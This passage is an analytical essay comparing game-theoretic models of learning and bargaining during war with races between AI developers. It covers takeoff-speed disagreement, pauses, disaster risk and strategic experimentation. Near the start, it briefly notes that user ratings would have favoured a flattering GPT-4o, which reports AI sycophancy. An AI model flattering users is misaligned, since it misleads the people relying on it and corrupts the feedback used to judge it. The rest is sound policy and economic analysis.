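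Restricted access, where a developer offers a model only to approved users, is better suited to dangerous abilities. It keeps out most people who would misuse the model and makes the rest easier to trace. But with so few misusers, the developer learns little about misuse. Approved users are also likely to be more skilled than the general public, so a developer who relies on their results may overestimate the model's value to others.

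Developers could combine a staged release with a randomised trial. Li and colleagues randomly chose which classes would get AI tools immediately and which would wait one teaching term. The waiting classes served as the comparison group, and every instructor eventually got the tools. An AI company that releases a model gradually could choose the first users by lottery and publish the comparison. It would need to decide beforehand what to measure and what result would stop the release. User ratings alone would have favoured the flattering GPT-4o. A company with a rival close behind might accept a two-week delay for half its customers, which is long enough to find many faults but not to learn whether students know more at the end of the year.

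## How fighting reveals information in models of war

States at war, like companies that release a product, find out things they couldn't have tested beforehand. Fearon's example of two parties fighting over $100 leaves out this learning because it treats the fight as a lottery that neither side can stop halfway to settle. But *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003) points out that most wars end in a settlement before either side collapses. The lottery model can't explain when or why these settlements happen.

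Costly-process models divide a war into rounds and let the sides bargain in between, so fighting destroys things but also produces information.

### Offers, refusals and battles

In *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, Powell (2004) models a dispute between two states, one of which lacks a fact about the other. It may not know how much its rival would suffer by fighting, or how likely its rival is to win. Each round has up to four steps:

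- The uninformed state offers its rival a share of the territory.
- The rival accepts, which ends the war, or refuses.
- After a refusal they may fight, and either may collapse and lose everything.
- If both survive, the uninformed state updates its beliefs and makes another offer.

A refusal is evidence of strength, because a weak state has more reason to take a poor offer. Suppose the uninformed state thinks its rival is 80% likely to be weak. A weak rival would refuse the first offer half the time, and a strong one would always refuse it. A refusal then lowers its estimate that the rival is weak from 80% to 67%. If the rival then survives a battle that had a 30% chance of destroying a weak state and a 10% chance of destroying a strong one, the estimate falls to 61%.

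As the uninformed state comes to think its rival is stronger, it raises its offer. The weakest types of rival accept early, and stronger types hold out for more. Screening means learning a rival's type from which offers it accepts or refuses.

### Uncertainty about costs and uncertainty about power

How much fighting this takes depends on what the uninformed state doesn't know. Powell found that if that state is unsure only of its rival's costs, and can make many offers before the first battle, the two sides settle with little or no fighting. If it is unsure of their relative power, the two sides may have to fight at least one battle, however fast it makes offers.

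A simple example shows why costs are the easier case. States A and B are dividing 100 points of territory. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and A would lose 10 points by fighting. A tough B would also lose 10, so it would accept only 40 or more. A soft B would lose 30, so it would accept 20 or more. If A could make only one offer and thought B was 80% likely to be soft, it would offer 20 and accept a 20% risk of war.

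But if A can make a second offer before the armies meet, it will want to raise its offer to 40 after a refusal, since that leaves it 60 points and a war would leave it only 40. A soft B can foresee this, so it refuses 20 as well. A might as well offer about 40 at once, and there is no war. This reasoning follows what economists call the Coase conjecture, the idea that a seller who can't resist cutting its price later will struggle to charge a high price now.

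Now suppose A knows B's costs but not its strength. Fighting takes 5 points from each side. A strong B would win 60% of the time, so it accepts nothing below 55, while a weak B would win 20% of the time and accepts 15. Offering 55 leaves A with 45, which is better than the 35 it expects from fighting a strong B but far worse than the 75 it expects from fighting a weak one. A would rather fight than offer 55 unless it thinks there is less than a 25% chance that B is weak.

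B's refusals lower that estimate only slowly, because a weak B gains so much by passing for a strong one, but the result of a battle is harder to fake. In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) compare the problem to buying a used car from somebody who knows its faults, where the buyer has to worry about why the seller is willing to accept the price. In war, though, the hidden fact concerns what happens if the two sides don't make a deal, and they can learn about that by fighting.

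### The negotiating table and the battlefield

In Slantchev's model, both sides take turns making offers. They fight over a row of military objectives, one battle at a time, and a side that captures them all can impose its terms. One side knows its chance of winning each battle, while the other knows only that its rival may be weak, moderately strong or very strong.

The uninformed side can learn about its rival's strength from negotiations and from battles. A weak rival can mislead it by making bold demands, but can't manipulate the results of battles for long. Those results are noisy, though. If a strong rival would win 60% of battles and a weak one 40%, and both kinds seemed equally likely at the start, the rival would have to win eight more battles than it lost before the uninformed side could be 95% sure that the rival was strong.

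Bargaining can be much quicker. When the sides care enough about the future, Slantchev's model has a solution in which the uninformed side starts with an offer that only a weak rival accepts. If its rival refuses, they fight a battle. A moderately strong rival then makes a reasonable counteroffer, while a very strong one shows its strength by demanding something it knows the other side will reject, since a weaker state wouldn't be willing to accept the delay. After a second battle, the uninformed side makes an offer good enough for a very strong rival, and the war ends. The uninformed side learns mostly from its rival's willingness to keep fighting, and less from who wins the battles.

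Slantchev concedes that part of this result comes from requiring each side to keep making offers. Real governments often refuse to talk during a war, perhaps because talking would reveal so much.

His principle of convergence is that fighting stops being useful once it no longer provides information, which happens when the sides agree closely enough on how likely the various outcomes are. They can then bargain over the average outcome without agreeing on who will win. In the model, if both sides know the odds of each battle from the start, they settle immediately.

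The principle implies that a weak state may start a war it expects to lose if its enemy overestimates its strength, because it can fight briefly and then accept better terms than an enemy that knew the truth would have offered. Patience also makes war more likely, because a state that cares about the distant future has more to gain from a better settlement and will tolerate more fighting to get one.

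### When both sides have the same evidence

In the models above, one side knows something that the other doesn't. In Smith and Stam's model of conflicting priors, from *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), neither state has private information, but the two disagree about which of them would eventually win. Each state already knows what the other believes and thinks the other is wrong, so offers and refusals can't change either state's mind, and only battles can bring their beliefs together.

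How long that takes depends on how firmly they hold their priors. Suppose state A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a typical battle, state B thinks A's chance is 30%, and each holds its view about as firmly as if it had already watched ten battles. If the two then win equally often, their estimates get closer:

| Battles fought | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Gap |
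|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| 10 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 40 | 54% | 46% | 8 points |

If these are also their estimates of who would win the war, and more fighting would destroy 20% of the prize, a settlement becomes possible just after the tenth battle, because their remaining disagreement is smaller than what they would lose by continuing. If each side had started out as confident as if it had already watched 100 battles, the gap between their estimates after ten more would still be 36 points.

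Slantchev objected that the players in this model aren't rational, because they ignore each other's behaviour in negotiations. This criticism is fair if a rival's confidence might come from information the other side lacks, but weaker if both sides have all the same information and interpret it differently.

### Can mutual optimism cause a war?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when both sides are confident of doing well. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay set out to prove that such optimism cannot cause a war between rational states.

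They illustrate their argument with a bet that rational players never take. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. If both would play only with a 4, 5 or 6, a 4 can at best tie, so neither should play with a 4. Once both know that, a 5 can at best tie, so neither should play with a 5 either. That leaves only a pair of 6s, with which they would tie and pay the fee for nothing.

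Fey and Ramsay's theorem extends this to states with common priors. A rival's readiness to fight suggests that it has favorable private information, so a confident state that notices this readiness should become less confident. The theorem also requires that both states can see that war is about to begin and that either can prevent it by choosing a settlement. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news, though it can fail if they make worse errors.

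In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar dispute the condition that either side can prevent the war, since an attacker doesn't need its victim's permission. They construct a game in which a state that likes the status quo can always reopen talks when its dissatisfied rival chooses to fight. War never occurs in this game, but the satisfied state never concedes anything either, because its rival cannot force it to. They argue that Fey and Ramsay's theorem produces peace in much the same way, by letting one side impose terms that the other considers worse than war.

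Slantchev and Tarar instead use the risk-return trade-off, in which one state makes a final offer, as the laggard did in the earlier example. War then occurs only if both states are optimistic, in the sense that the state making the offer is confident enough to offer little and its rival is in fact strong.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this reply. They said that the first state would learn from a refusal that its rival was strong, so at the last moment it would no longer be optimistic and would want to offer more. Only the rules of the game would stop it from doing so. Slantchev and Tarar show that this argument depends on there being just two kinds of rival. In a version with three equally likely kinds, the rival has a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of winning, and each side loses a tenth of the prize by fighting. The first state does best by offering 15% of the prize, which only the weakest kind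 accepts. After a refusal, it knows that its rival is one of the two stronger kinds. If it could make one more final offer, it would offer 40% and again risk a war, even though 65% would guarantee peace.

Slantchev and Tarar have the better argument about war, since one state can usually start a war alone. Fey and Ramsay's theorem is more relevant to contests that, like bets, need both sides' consent. Their reasoning about the dice is useful in either case, because it shows that a state should treat its rival's willingness to fight as evidence before relying on its own confidence.

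### The dispute over common priors

The dice argument fails if the players have different priors. Alice has no reason to worry about Bob's willingness to play if she thinks he is bad at judging dice. Whether mutual optimism can cause a war that both states could have prevented therefore depends on whether rational states can have different priors.

Fey and Ramsay (2005) argue in *The Common Priors Assumption* that Smith and Stam did not need to abandon that assumption, because states can share a prior and still draw different conclusions from the same news. Suppose there are six equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 6, and country A would win a war only in the first two. From private information, A knows that the true situation is 2, 5 or 6, and B knows that it is 2, 3 or 5. Each therefore gives A a one-in-three chance of winning. Then both learn that the situation is not 3. A had already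 ruled that out, so its estimate doesn't change, but B is left with 2 and 5 and now gives A an even chance. Their estimates now differ because of a fact they both learned, though they would eventually agree if they learned enough.

Fey and Ramsay also ask where different priors could come from. They argue that education, culture and experience are forms of information, so a common prior can account for differences that come from them. If the differences come from nothing, saying that states fight because of their priors explains about as much as saying that they fight because they like it. Smith and Stam (2006) replied in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that their own approach is useful for studying how rational rivals who disagree might settle during a war.

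Fey and Ramsay (2007) proved that every model with different priors and perfect reasoning has an equivalent model with a common prior and flawed reasoning, and vice versa. The states would make the same choices in both, so no one could tell from their behaviour alone which model was right. A mediator might still find the distinction useful, because showing each side the other's evidence could resolve a disagreement that comes from private information but not one that comes from different priors.

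### Why learning can be slow

Fearon (2007) observes in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that under Powell's model, even a war about relative power should be short if the sides can make offers quickly. But real wars are often long. According to Fearon and Jin, the median war between states since 1945 lasted 3.4 months and the longest about ten years. For civil wars, the median was eight years and the longest more than 60.

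Fearon and Jin look for an explanation in a model of a government fighting rebels. The government makes all the offers and initially believes there is a 75% chance that the rebels are the weak kind. The table gives the longest that a war could last in three versions of the model before the government offered enough to end it:

| What the government doesn't know | With monthly offers | With faster offers |
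|---|---|---|
| The rebels' costs | 3 months | 3 days (daily offers) |
| Their costs, and whether they have a 49% or 51% chance of any eventual victory | 9 months | 6.6 months (daily offers) |
| Their costs, and whether the army can ever defeat them | 35 months | 33 months (weekly offers) |

When only costs are uncertain, daily offers almost eliminate the war, as Powell found. But a difference of two percentage points in the rebels' prospects is enough to make the war last for months. The reason is the same one that kept A from offering 55 points in the earlier example. Once the government's offers have risen past a certain level, it would rather fight weak rebels than have them accept, so in the model weak rebels hardly ever accept. Refusals then become uninformative, and the government's beliefs barely change for a long time.

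These figures depend on the government keeping its word. Fearon had argued that it may not. If rebels accept a modest offer, they reveal that they are weak, and the government can then worsen the terms. He calls this the ratchet effect. Weak rebels who foresee it will refuse every offer that strong rebels would refuse, so the government can tell them apart only by fighting and seeing whether they survive.

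Fearon and Jin's formulas show how long that could take. In the last version in the table, the army can never defeat strong rebels, but weak ones survive for only a year on average. If the rebels keep fighting, the government's estimate of the probability that they are weak falls from 75% to 52% after one year and 29% after two. The government doesn't make a serious offer until that probability is down to about 2%, which takes five years. It waits because crushing the rebels would let it keep everything permanently, and it loses comparatively little from each year of fighting.

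This would explain why warring sides often stick to extreme demands for years and then suddenly negotiate. But Fearon and Jin say their model is too simple to take its durations literally. The five-year figure also depends on the government being patient. If it discounted the future at 20% a year instead of 5%, it would make a serious offer after about three and a half years.

### When more information doesn't bring peace

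Even informative battles can make a settlement less likely for a while. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) models a country that initially considers every probability of winning, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. The country sees the result of one battle and then makes a final offer to a rival that knows the true odds.

If each side would lose a tenth of the prize in a war, the country demands 90% of the prize before any battle, and the risk of war is 80%. After losing a battle, it demands only 70%, which by itself makes war less likely. But the defeat also means that its rival is probably stronger than it had thought, and so less willing to concede. This second effect is larger, so the risk of war rises to 84%, even though the country is now less uncertain.

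A victory in the battle would have reduced the risk to 67%. Since the two results are equally likely beforehand, the battle lowers the risk to about 76% on average. Fey therefore shows that the outcome of a particular battle can raise the risk of war, but not that information usually causes wars. He does prove that for any number of battles, there are costs of war so low that most possible results would raise the risk. But when the costs are that low, war is already almost certain, so the risk can't rise by much. As the number of battles grows without limit, the risk falls to zero.

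*Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (*British Journal of Political Science*, 2011) raises a more basic challenge by dropping the assumption that the sides take turns making offers. With turns, a side that refuses an offer must wait a fixed time for the next one and suffer losses in the meantime, which gives it a reason to accept now. If the sides can make or accept an offer at any moment, that reason disappears. Each then holds out for extreme terms, hoping the other will give in, until they have fought much of the war. Their uncertainty shrinks over time, but they don't use what they have learned to narrow their differences.

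That model leaves out uncertainty about military capability, so it is closer to Powell's easy case, in which rapid offers were supposed to make fighting almost unnecessary. Slantchev had called his principle robust because he could derive versions of it from several models, but all of them divided the war into turns. Powell had warned that the course of such a war may be quite sensitive to how the sides bargain. We can fairly safely conclude from this work that fighting can provide information that talking can't, but it is much less certain how soon the sides will act on that information.

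### Wars about promises

Some long wars may have little to do with information. From January 1943, the Allies demanded Germany's unconditional surrender. According to Fearon, this was largely because they didn't believe any deal with Hitler would hold. They could have known the exact strength of the German army and still refused to negotiate. Civil wars can raise the same problem. A weak government may offer rebels a share of power, but it can take that share back once they have disarmed and it has recovered.

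That explanation is incomplete, because on its own it implies that such wars should end only when one side wins or an outsider enforces a deal. But most wars between states end in negotiated settlements, as do perhaps a third of civil wars, and not all of these settlements have outside guarantees. Fearon adds that the sides often seem able to settle because they have learned something by fighting. The ratchet effect combines the two explanations, since the government's inability to keep a promise forces it to learn on the battlefield.

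Fearon and Jin suggest that a third party could shorten a war caused by misplaced optimism if it gave both sides better military analysis. If the rebels instead fear that the government will exploit any concession, better analysis won't help, and the third party would have to guarantee the deal.

### Evidence from real wars

If battles work as these models suggest, their results should help predict when wars end. Fey describes two attempts to test this. In 2008, Ramsay used data on individual battles and found little support for the idea that their outcomes provide information that ends wars. In 2014, Kaplow and Gartzke built a data set that measures military uncertainty directly, and found preliminary support for the idea that there is less conflict when uncertainty falls.

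Fey isn't surprised that the results are mixed. If some battles hasten a settlement and others delay it, a study of their average effect may find none, even though both sides learned a good deal from each battle.

In case studies of six major wars between states, Dan Reiter examined 22 key decisions about whether to end the fighting. Fearon and Jin report that after a serious defeat, leaders often kept their demands the same and sometimes asked for more. They should have asked for less if they were simply adjusting their demands to their chances of winning. Reiter gave three main reasons: leaders doubted that the enemy would honour an agreement, they worried that a concession would make them look weak, and they could wait in case their luck changed.

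Fearon and Jin take this as evidence for the ratchet effect, because leaders who were merely overconfident should have steadily lowered their demands as they suffered defeats. Six wars are too few to show how common the pattern is. But Reiter's second reason is also a problem for the statistical studies. A leader who fears looking weak may learn a great deal from a defeat and still make the same demands, so researchers who measure learning by changes in demands would miss it.

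## Whether racing reveals information as fighting does

In costly-process models, fighting can bring a settlement closer because the sides learn things they couldn't find out by talking. AI developers also learn by building and using their systems, so a race might produce the evidence that lets rivals agree to end it. The argument has six steps:

1. The rivals disagree so much about how AI will develop that no deal suits both.
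2. They can't settle the disagreement by talking.
3. Each round of building produces evidence about it.
4. Both sides see the evidence.
5. Their beliefs converge.
6. A settlement becomes possible while they still have something to gain from it.

### How a race could end in a deal

In the earlier example, the leader would win 90 of the 100 points if takeoff is fast and 60 if it is slow, and each side loses 10 points by racing. The leader is 90% sure of a fast takeoff and the laggard thinks it is only 10% likely, so no fixed split of the points would satisfy both.

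Suppose both now build a new generation of models, and the results are three times as likely if takeoff will be slow as if it will be fast. Each side should then divide its odds of a fast takeoff by three. The leader's odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. The table shows what happens if later rounds give equally strong evidence for a slow takeoff:

| Rounds of evidence | Leader's estimate of a fast takeoff | Laggard's estimate | Least the leader accepts | Most the laggard concedes | Room for a deal |
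|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 77 | 73 | none |
| 1 | 75% | 3.6% | 72.5 | 71.1 | none |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% | 65 | 70.4 | 5.4 points |
| 3 | 25% | 0.4% | 57.5 | 70.1 | 12.6 points |

After two rounds, any split that gives the leader between 65 and about 70 points is better for both than continuing to race. In Smith and Stam's model of war, battles have the same effect on beliefs.

Two rounds of evidence for a fast takeoff would also have opened a range, from about 80 to 85. One result in each direction would have left both sides where they started. If each round points the right way three times in four, the first two have a 62.5% chance of agreeing.

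In the table, each side loses almost nothing during the rounds, so each still has 10 points to save by settling. Suppose instead that the race lasts five rounds and each side loses two points per round. After two rounds, each has only six points left to save. The leader then demands 69 and the laggard concedes about 66, so there is still no deal. After the third round, both would accept a settlement between 63.5 and about 64, but by then they have together lost 12 of the 20 points that settling at the start would have saved.

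### When the lead moves

Racing can also change who is ahead, and by how much. Suppose the leader pulls further ahead during the first two rounds, which adds six points to its share whether takeoff is fast or slow. If both sides know this, the range moves up from 65–70.4 to 71–76.4 and is as wide as before. But if the laggard doesn't know about the gain, it still concedes at most 70.4 while the leader now demands at least 71, so the range that the evidence opened closes again.

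A lead that both sides can see may also prevent a deal if they expect it to keep growing. After two rounds, the laggard expects about 30 points from racing on. Suppose the leader offers 33, but the laggard thinks the leader will keep improving its systems internally and reopen the agreement a year later, leaving the laggard with 15. The laggard would then rather race now. This is the commitment problem from the models of war, and more evidence about takeoff speed wouldn't solve it.

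Who is ahead may also affect how carefully the rivals build. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis after the data failed to support their planned comparison, so it needs another test. If it holds up, a race from which the rivals learn something may also make the one that is behind more reckless.

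### Whether disagreement causes the race

Evidence can end a race only if disagreement about the facts sustains it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) attributes fast racing to two other forces: labs compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Better evidence about takeoff wouldn't remove either force. In an illustrative model with three labs, takeoff lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months if they all follow a common rule on research. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, ending the commercial contest would remove more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing and following the common rule.

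AI executives' statements fit this explanation. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that he thought he would and that Amodei agreed. But Amodei added that it would be very hard to make such an agreement enforceable. By September, after progress had visibly accelerated, both men were publicly calling for a slower pace. Since they had already favored a joint pause in January, the obstacle to an agreement was probably a lack of enforcement more than a lack of evidence from the race.

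The argument may fit governments better. A government that expects AI to transform warfare within three years would value the same treaty very differently from one that expects AI to be a useful but ordinary technology, and new systems could change either government's expectations.

### Talking, building and watching

In a war, the hidden fact is usually about one side, and that side has a reason to misrepresent it. Takeoff speed is a fact about the technology. If neither developer knows it, neither has an answer to hide, and they can share their data. Talking may still not resolve their disagreement if they have already seen the same data and hold different priors.

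Because of this difference, rivals also learn much less from bargaining. In Slantchev's model, the uninformed side learns mostly from its rival's willingness to keep fighting. But when the laggard in the example refuses an offer, the leader learns nothing new, because it already knew that the laggard expects a slow takeoff. Without private information on either side, the rivals have to learn from the equivalent of battles, which is slower. Once a developer has secret results, its refusals reveal something new, and the models of war fit better.

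They may also learn little from each generation of models. In the example, the range opens once the evidence adds up to about four to one. If the evidence from each generation favoured a slow takeoff by only 1.2 to 1, reaching that point would take eight generations. Evidence this weak may be closer to reality, because it would take a long time to distinguish accelerating progress from fading progress with measurements as uncertain as METR's.

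Both armies see who won a battle, but a developer can keep the results of a training run to itself. When only one rival learns the results, their bargaining positions may move further apart. If only the leader sees two rounds of evidence for a fast takeoff, it raises its demand from 77 to almost 80, while the laggard still concedes at most 73. The leader could publish its results, but the laggard would have to wonder which ones it had left out.

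Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger that its research adds, so the labs slow down to the pace they would choose together. In that case, full disclosure would end the race by removing the prize for winning it, whether or not the labs changed their minds about takeoff.

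Even public results bring rivals' beliefs together only if the rivals agree on what the results mean. Suppose that after two slow generations the laggard becomes more convinced of its view, while the leader blames a temporary chip shortage and keeps its estimate at 90%. The gap between the leader's demand and the laggard's best offer then grows from 4 points to 6.6. METR and Tadepalli similarly disagreed about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, partly because they counted different things as causes.

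### A round that may be the last

A state can usually lose a battle and still negotiate. In an AI race, evidence for a slow takeoff can build up gradually, as one generation of systems after another fails to bring an intelligence explosion, but the clearest evidence for a fast takeoff is the takeoff itself. By the time the laggard sees it, the leader may no longer need anything the laggard can offer. A race may therefore be much better at producing agreement if takeoff is slow, when agreement matters less.

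In Powell's model of war, a side can also collapse in any battle, but its rival then gets the whole prize. An AI disaster could leave both sides with nothing. If each round carried a 5% chance of such a disaster, the rivals would face about a 10% chance of one over the two rounds that open the range in the example. They would then have nothing left to divide, even if they had learned enough to settle.

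### Racing when the danger is known

*Racing to Ruin* models a contest that does not reveal the danger. Two firms improve a technology at the same constant speed until they choose to stop, and they can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Every advance of the leading technology risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped.

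The firms know from the start how likely disaster is at each level of technology. They don't know at which level it will happen, but they learn nothing new about the risk of the next step by surviving the last one. They may race anyway, because a firm keeps going as long as another step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than its chance of losing them all.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, Fudenberg and Koh can put limits on how far the technology goes. It gets at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never advanced. It goes no further than the point where a firm would stop if it were tied with its rival and believed the rival was about to stop. At that point, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too.

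In one of their examples, a firm's progress increases its prize at 30% a year and also wins it a larger market share. The risk of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. If market share responds moderately to a lead, the formulas imply that the firms advance the technology between 1.9 and 3.5 years' progress beyond its starting point.

A stop does less good if the rival is slow to notice it. Suppose the firms discount the future at 10% a year, and a firm's profits rise by 50% a year from its own progress and fall by 25% a year from its rival's. If racing would bring disaster after one year on average, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. If disaster would take 20 months on average, the delay must exceed seven years. Shorter delays alone would not keep the firms racing forever, but they would make them overshoot,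 since each would prefer the other to stop first.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the riskier technology and an average delay of two years, the formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race until disaster |
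| Above about 17% | Racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each firm thinks its rival is 50% likely to be rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. Little trust is needed because a joint stop is so valuable when disaster is so near.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can prolong a race. At 10% trust, two rational firms may both stop immediately if the news takes two years to arrive. If it takes 15 months, each is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium. Restoring that equilibrium would take much faster news or more trust.

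If the firms in this model learned about the danger as they built, evidence of a higher risk at every level would bring both limits closer, and the firms would stop sooner. But this depends on the risk ending when they stop. If the technology they have already built stays dangerous, Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher background risk prolongs the race, because the firms have less expected future profit to lose. Learning that the danger was already severe could therefore make them less cautious. For example, suppose a firm's profits grow by 10% for each year of racing, it discounts the future at 5%, and each year of racing adds two percentage points to the permanent annual risk of disaster. The firm would stop if the existing annual risk were 5%, but would keep racing if it were 35%.

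A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets the firms pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster is possible only when the leading technology is ahead of it. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is in a middle range, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do, and keeping pace can fail if firms hide new models internally for too long. If the danger is higher still, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Because safety research advances at the same rate however fast the firms build, the paper leaves out the possibility that racing helps researchers learn how to make AI safe.

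### When uncertainty favours a pause

Uncertainty may sometimes help states reach a deal, though the argument for learning through racing treats it as an obstacle. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards artificial superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which would be a catastrophe for both.

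The model includes a measure of technological uncertainty, σ (sigma). When σ is small, even a slight advantage nearly guarantees victory. When it is larger, the result depends more on luck, so extra speed is worth less. The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states when the loser of a safe race gets nothing. It shows how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before a state prefers to pause:

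| | Small uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | Moderate uncertainty (σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| If the rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

With moderate uncertainty, a state will pause to avoid a catastrophe half as bad, provided its rival pauses too. If the first few rounds of a race showed that speed would decide the winner, each state would have more reason to race. This accurate information would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

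Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas it is noise in who wins. The two can have different effects. If there is a 50% chance that superintelligence is impossible, and racing would make no difference in that case, the gains from racing and the expected harm both fall by half, so a state would make the same choice as if superintelligence were certainly possible. Proof that it is possible would therefore not, by itself, favour racing. The states in the model also choose only once, so they never learn anything. Roussel and colleagues compare a more predictable contest with a less predictable one, which is only indirect evidence about what happens when rivals move from one to the other.

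### Who pays for the experiment

Economists have a separate set of models for experiments that benefit more than one party. Players repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one that may be worthless, like a gambler choosing between two slot machines. Bolton and Harris (1999) extended this problem from one player to several. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) showed that if the players' choices depend only on what they currently believe, they experiment too little, because each would rather let the others experiment and learn from their results. *Bandits in the lab* (2021) reports the same free-riding in a laboratory version of the game.

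Suppose two companies take turns deciding whether to run an experiment that costs 1. If the technology works, each experiment has a 20% chance of paying 10; otherwise it never pays anything. Both companies initially think there is a 50% chance that the technology works, and they value a payoff in the next round at 90% of one now. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) gives formulas for this case. If the companies see each other's results, they give up after five failures between them. If they were maximising their joint payoff, they would try seven times.

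Renault and colleagues prove that if each company sees only whether the other is experimenting, and neither chooses at random, the companies run at least the best number of experiments and at most twice as many. In this example, the range is 7 to 14. A company that sees its rival persist will suspect that the rival has had a success, which encourages the company to continue too. The rival may even persist in order to create that impression. Similarly, an AI developer that sees a secretive competitor buy more chips may suspect that the competitor has found good returns to scale, although the competitor may know no more than the developer does.

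An AI race is also likely to reverse the free-riding result because one developer's success sets the other back, which doesn't happen in these models. A developer that waits for its rival to pay for a training run learns from the result, if it can see it, but falls behind, while the rival gets a model it can sell or use for research. Both developers therefore have reasons to build besides learning, so they may run more experiments than they would if they decided jointly.

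Rivalry doesn't always have this effect. *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2023) models two scientists who can publish a modest finding now or keep working towards a breakthrough. Only the first to publish gets any credit, so both stop experimenting earlier than they would if they cooperated. Suppose a breakthrough is worth ten times as much as the modest finding, and waiting another round reduces the value of any result by 5%. Cooperating scientists should continue if the next round has at least a 0.6% chance of producing a breakthrough. A competing scientist who expects both of them to publish next round needs a chance of about 12%, because publishing now guarantees the credit, while waiting gives only an even chance of getting it.

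Both effects could appear in AI. Releasing a model doesn't end the contest the way publication does for the scientists, so developers may keep building larger ones. But each may also cut short its study of a model to release it before competitors release theirs. Developers would then produce plenty of evidence about what larger systems can do but too little about how any particular system behaves, especially over long periods of use.

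How much rivalry distorts research may also depend on how equal the rivals are. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) analyses a patent race in which two firms with shared beliefs act like a cartel only if they are equally able to exploit a promising new method. A clear leader and a laggard wouldn't meet that condition.

Free-riding isn't inevitable either. Hörner, Klein and Rady found that in many of these games, players can reach the best joint result if they can respond to each other's past behavior as well as to current beliefs. Two developers might therefore share the experimenting if each could see whether the other was doing its part.

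### Learning and bargaining together

A full test of the analogy needs a model in which rivals learn about the technology as they build and can make each other offers between rounds. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's two models react to each other but make no offers, and they already know the danger. The players in the slot-machine models learn but have no settlement to negotiate. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closer, since according to Fudenberg and Koh it studies a race to use a risky technology in which waiting allows more learning. Smith and Stam's model has both battles and offers, but the battles don't change what either side would do with a technology that could harm them both.

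Joining the two parts matters because rivals may not settle as soon as a deal becomes possible. After two rounds in the example, the laggard could offer the leader 65 points and keep 35. But the laggard is almost certain that takeoff will be slow, so it sees a 74% chance that the next round will bring more evidence for its view. The leader would then accept 57.5, leaving the laggard with 42.5. If the evidence went the other way, the laggard could still race and expect about 29. It can therefore expect about 39 points from waiting, before subtracting what it loses in the extra round. If that loss is less than four points, it will keep racing even though a deal is available.

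The leader can make a similar calculation, since it considers a fast takeoff much more likely than the laggard does. Each side expects the evidence to change the other's mind, so the disagreement that made the race informative can also prolong it.

### Getting information and justifying the race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out an argument for building quickly before rejecting the case for a race. Safety researchers may need more capable AI systems to study, as Anthropic argued, and may also need them as research assistants. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too. But this argument supports building advanced systems without requiring developers to compete. One careful developer could provide the same systems and allow more time to study them.

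Only a fight between two armies shows how that fight would go, but AI takeoff speed doesn't depend on whether a second company is racing the first. Competition does reveal a few things that a single developer couldn't, such as how quickly a rival can copy a new method or how much testing a company will skip under pressure. These things affect what each rival could expect from a race, so rivals may want to know them when they bargain. But they are a small part of what people want to learn about AI.

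The analogy with war is closest when the rivals are racing mainly because they disagree about the technology, can both see and interpret the results, and could enforce a deal. Each round of racing also has to be small enough for both sides to survive it with most of the prize intact. Such a race might end early because of what it revealed, but that alone wouldn't justify starting it.

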